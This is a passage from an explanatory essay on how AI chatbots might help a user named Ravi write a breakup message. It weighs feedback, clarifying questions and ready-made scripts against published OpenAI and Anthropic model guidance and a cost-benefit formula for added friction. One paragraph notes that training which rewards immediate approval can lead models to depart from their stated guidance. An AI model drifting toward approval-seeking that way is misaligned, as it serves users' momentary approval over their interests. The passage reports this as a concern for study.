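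Or the chatbot could ask Ravi to write a draft, which it would then comment on. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) write emails this way. They write a first draft alone, ask for at least two rounds of feedback and make every revision themselves. They are instructed not to ask the AI for replacement paragraphs. If Ravi writes "I can't do this any more. You'll be fine," the chatbot could point out that he is telling Elena how to feel in the second sentence, and he would have to decide what he meant by it.

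Comments leave Ravi with the most work, and he may have asked for a script because he couldn't face a blank screen. Comments also need to be specific. In a small side test of the TalkLife system, 30 volunteers could see an empathy score for their reply but no suggested sentences. They found the score harder to act on, and it wasn't clear whether their replies improved.

Two short questions look like the best default for Ravi. Answering them takes less effort than writing a draft and gives the chatbot the facts it lacks. But he should be able to skip them. Someone leaving a violent partner may need a brief, neutral text immediately, and a question about what the partner should understand could do harm. No experiment has compared the three approaches on real breakups, so the evidence for questions comes from studies of other kinds of writing.

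### What AI companies ask of their models

OpenAI addressed a related case in August 2025, when it announced changes to how ChatGPT handles important personal decisions. If someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, the company wrote, ChatGPT should help them think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give them an answer. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Under that section, models should support people's ties with others and avoid encouraging emotional reliance on the assistant.

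Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks it to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It treats reliance as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want a programming lesson unless they have said they want to improve their skills.

OpenAI's example is about whether to break up, while Ravi has asked for the wording. If he has already decided, a chatbot that writes his script is not making the decision for him. Anthropic's test is harder to apply, because the chatbot would have to guess whether Ravi will later be glad of the help or wish he had found his own words for the end of a two-year relationship. Asking him would be more reliable than guessing, which is another argument for the first question.

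Published guidance describes how a company wants its models to behave but doesn't guarantee that they will. Training that rewards immediate approval can lead them to behave differently. The Claude conversations in which users received scripts for message after message date from December 2025, before Anthropic published its constitution, so they can't show whether Claude now follows it.

### Who pays for the friction

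Every extra step costs more for some people than for others. The rule for checking drafts gives a way to compare the cost with the benefit. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong, and a question before each one raises the share of errors the sender avoids or catches from 20% to 60%. The question is worth answering when

$$0.10 \times (0.60 - 0.20) \times H > E$$

or when the harm *H* is more than 25 times the effort *E*. If answering takes Ravi 20 seconds, the question pays off for any error that would take more than about eight minutes to put right. For someone who needs two minutes to type the answer on a speech device, the threshold rises to 50 minutes. A question that is sensible for Ravi would waste that person's time on most messages.

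The TalkLife results add to the case against compulsory friction, because the people who found the replies hardest to write gained most from suggested wording. Requiring everyone to write a first draft would burden them most, along with people who have dyslexia or limited English.

Adults are also entitled to decide that a message isn't worth their effort. But if everything is left to their settings, they may switch off the steps that protect them best, because people tend to dislike those steps. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to make a real difference. Software can't easily identify those cases in personal messages, but the sender often can. Ravi could have the app ask him what he wants to say before it drafts anything to Elena or his parents, and skip the question when he writes to his landlord. A person using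 a speech device could choose recipients in the same way and answer by tapping one of a few intentions, such as "say sorry" or "say no", or by typing something else.
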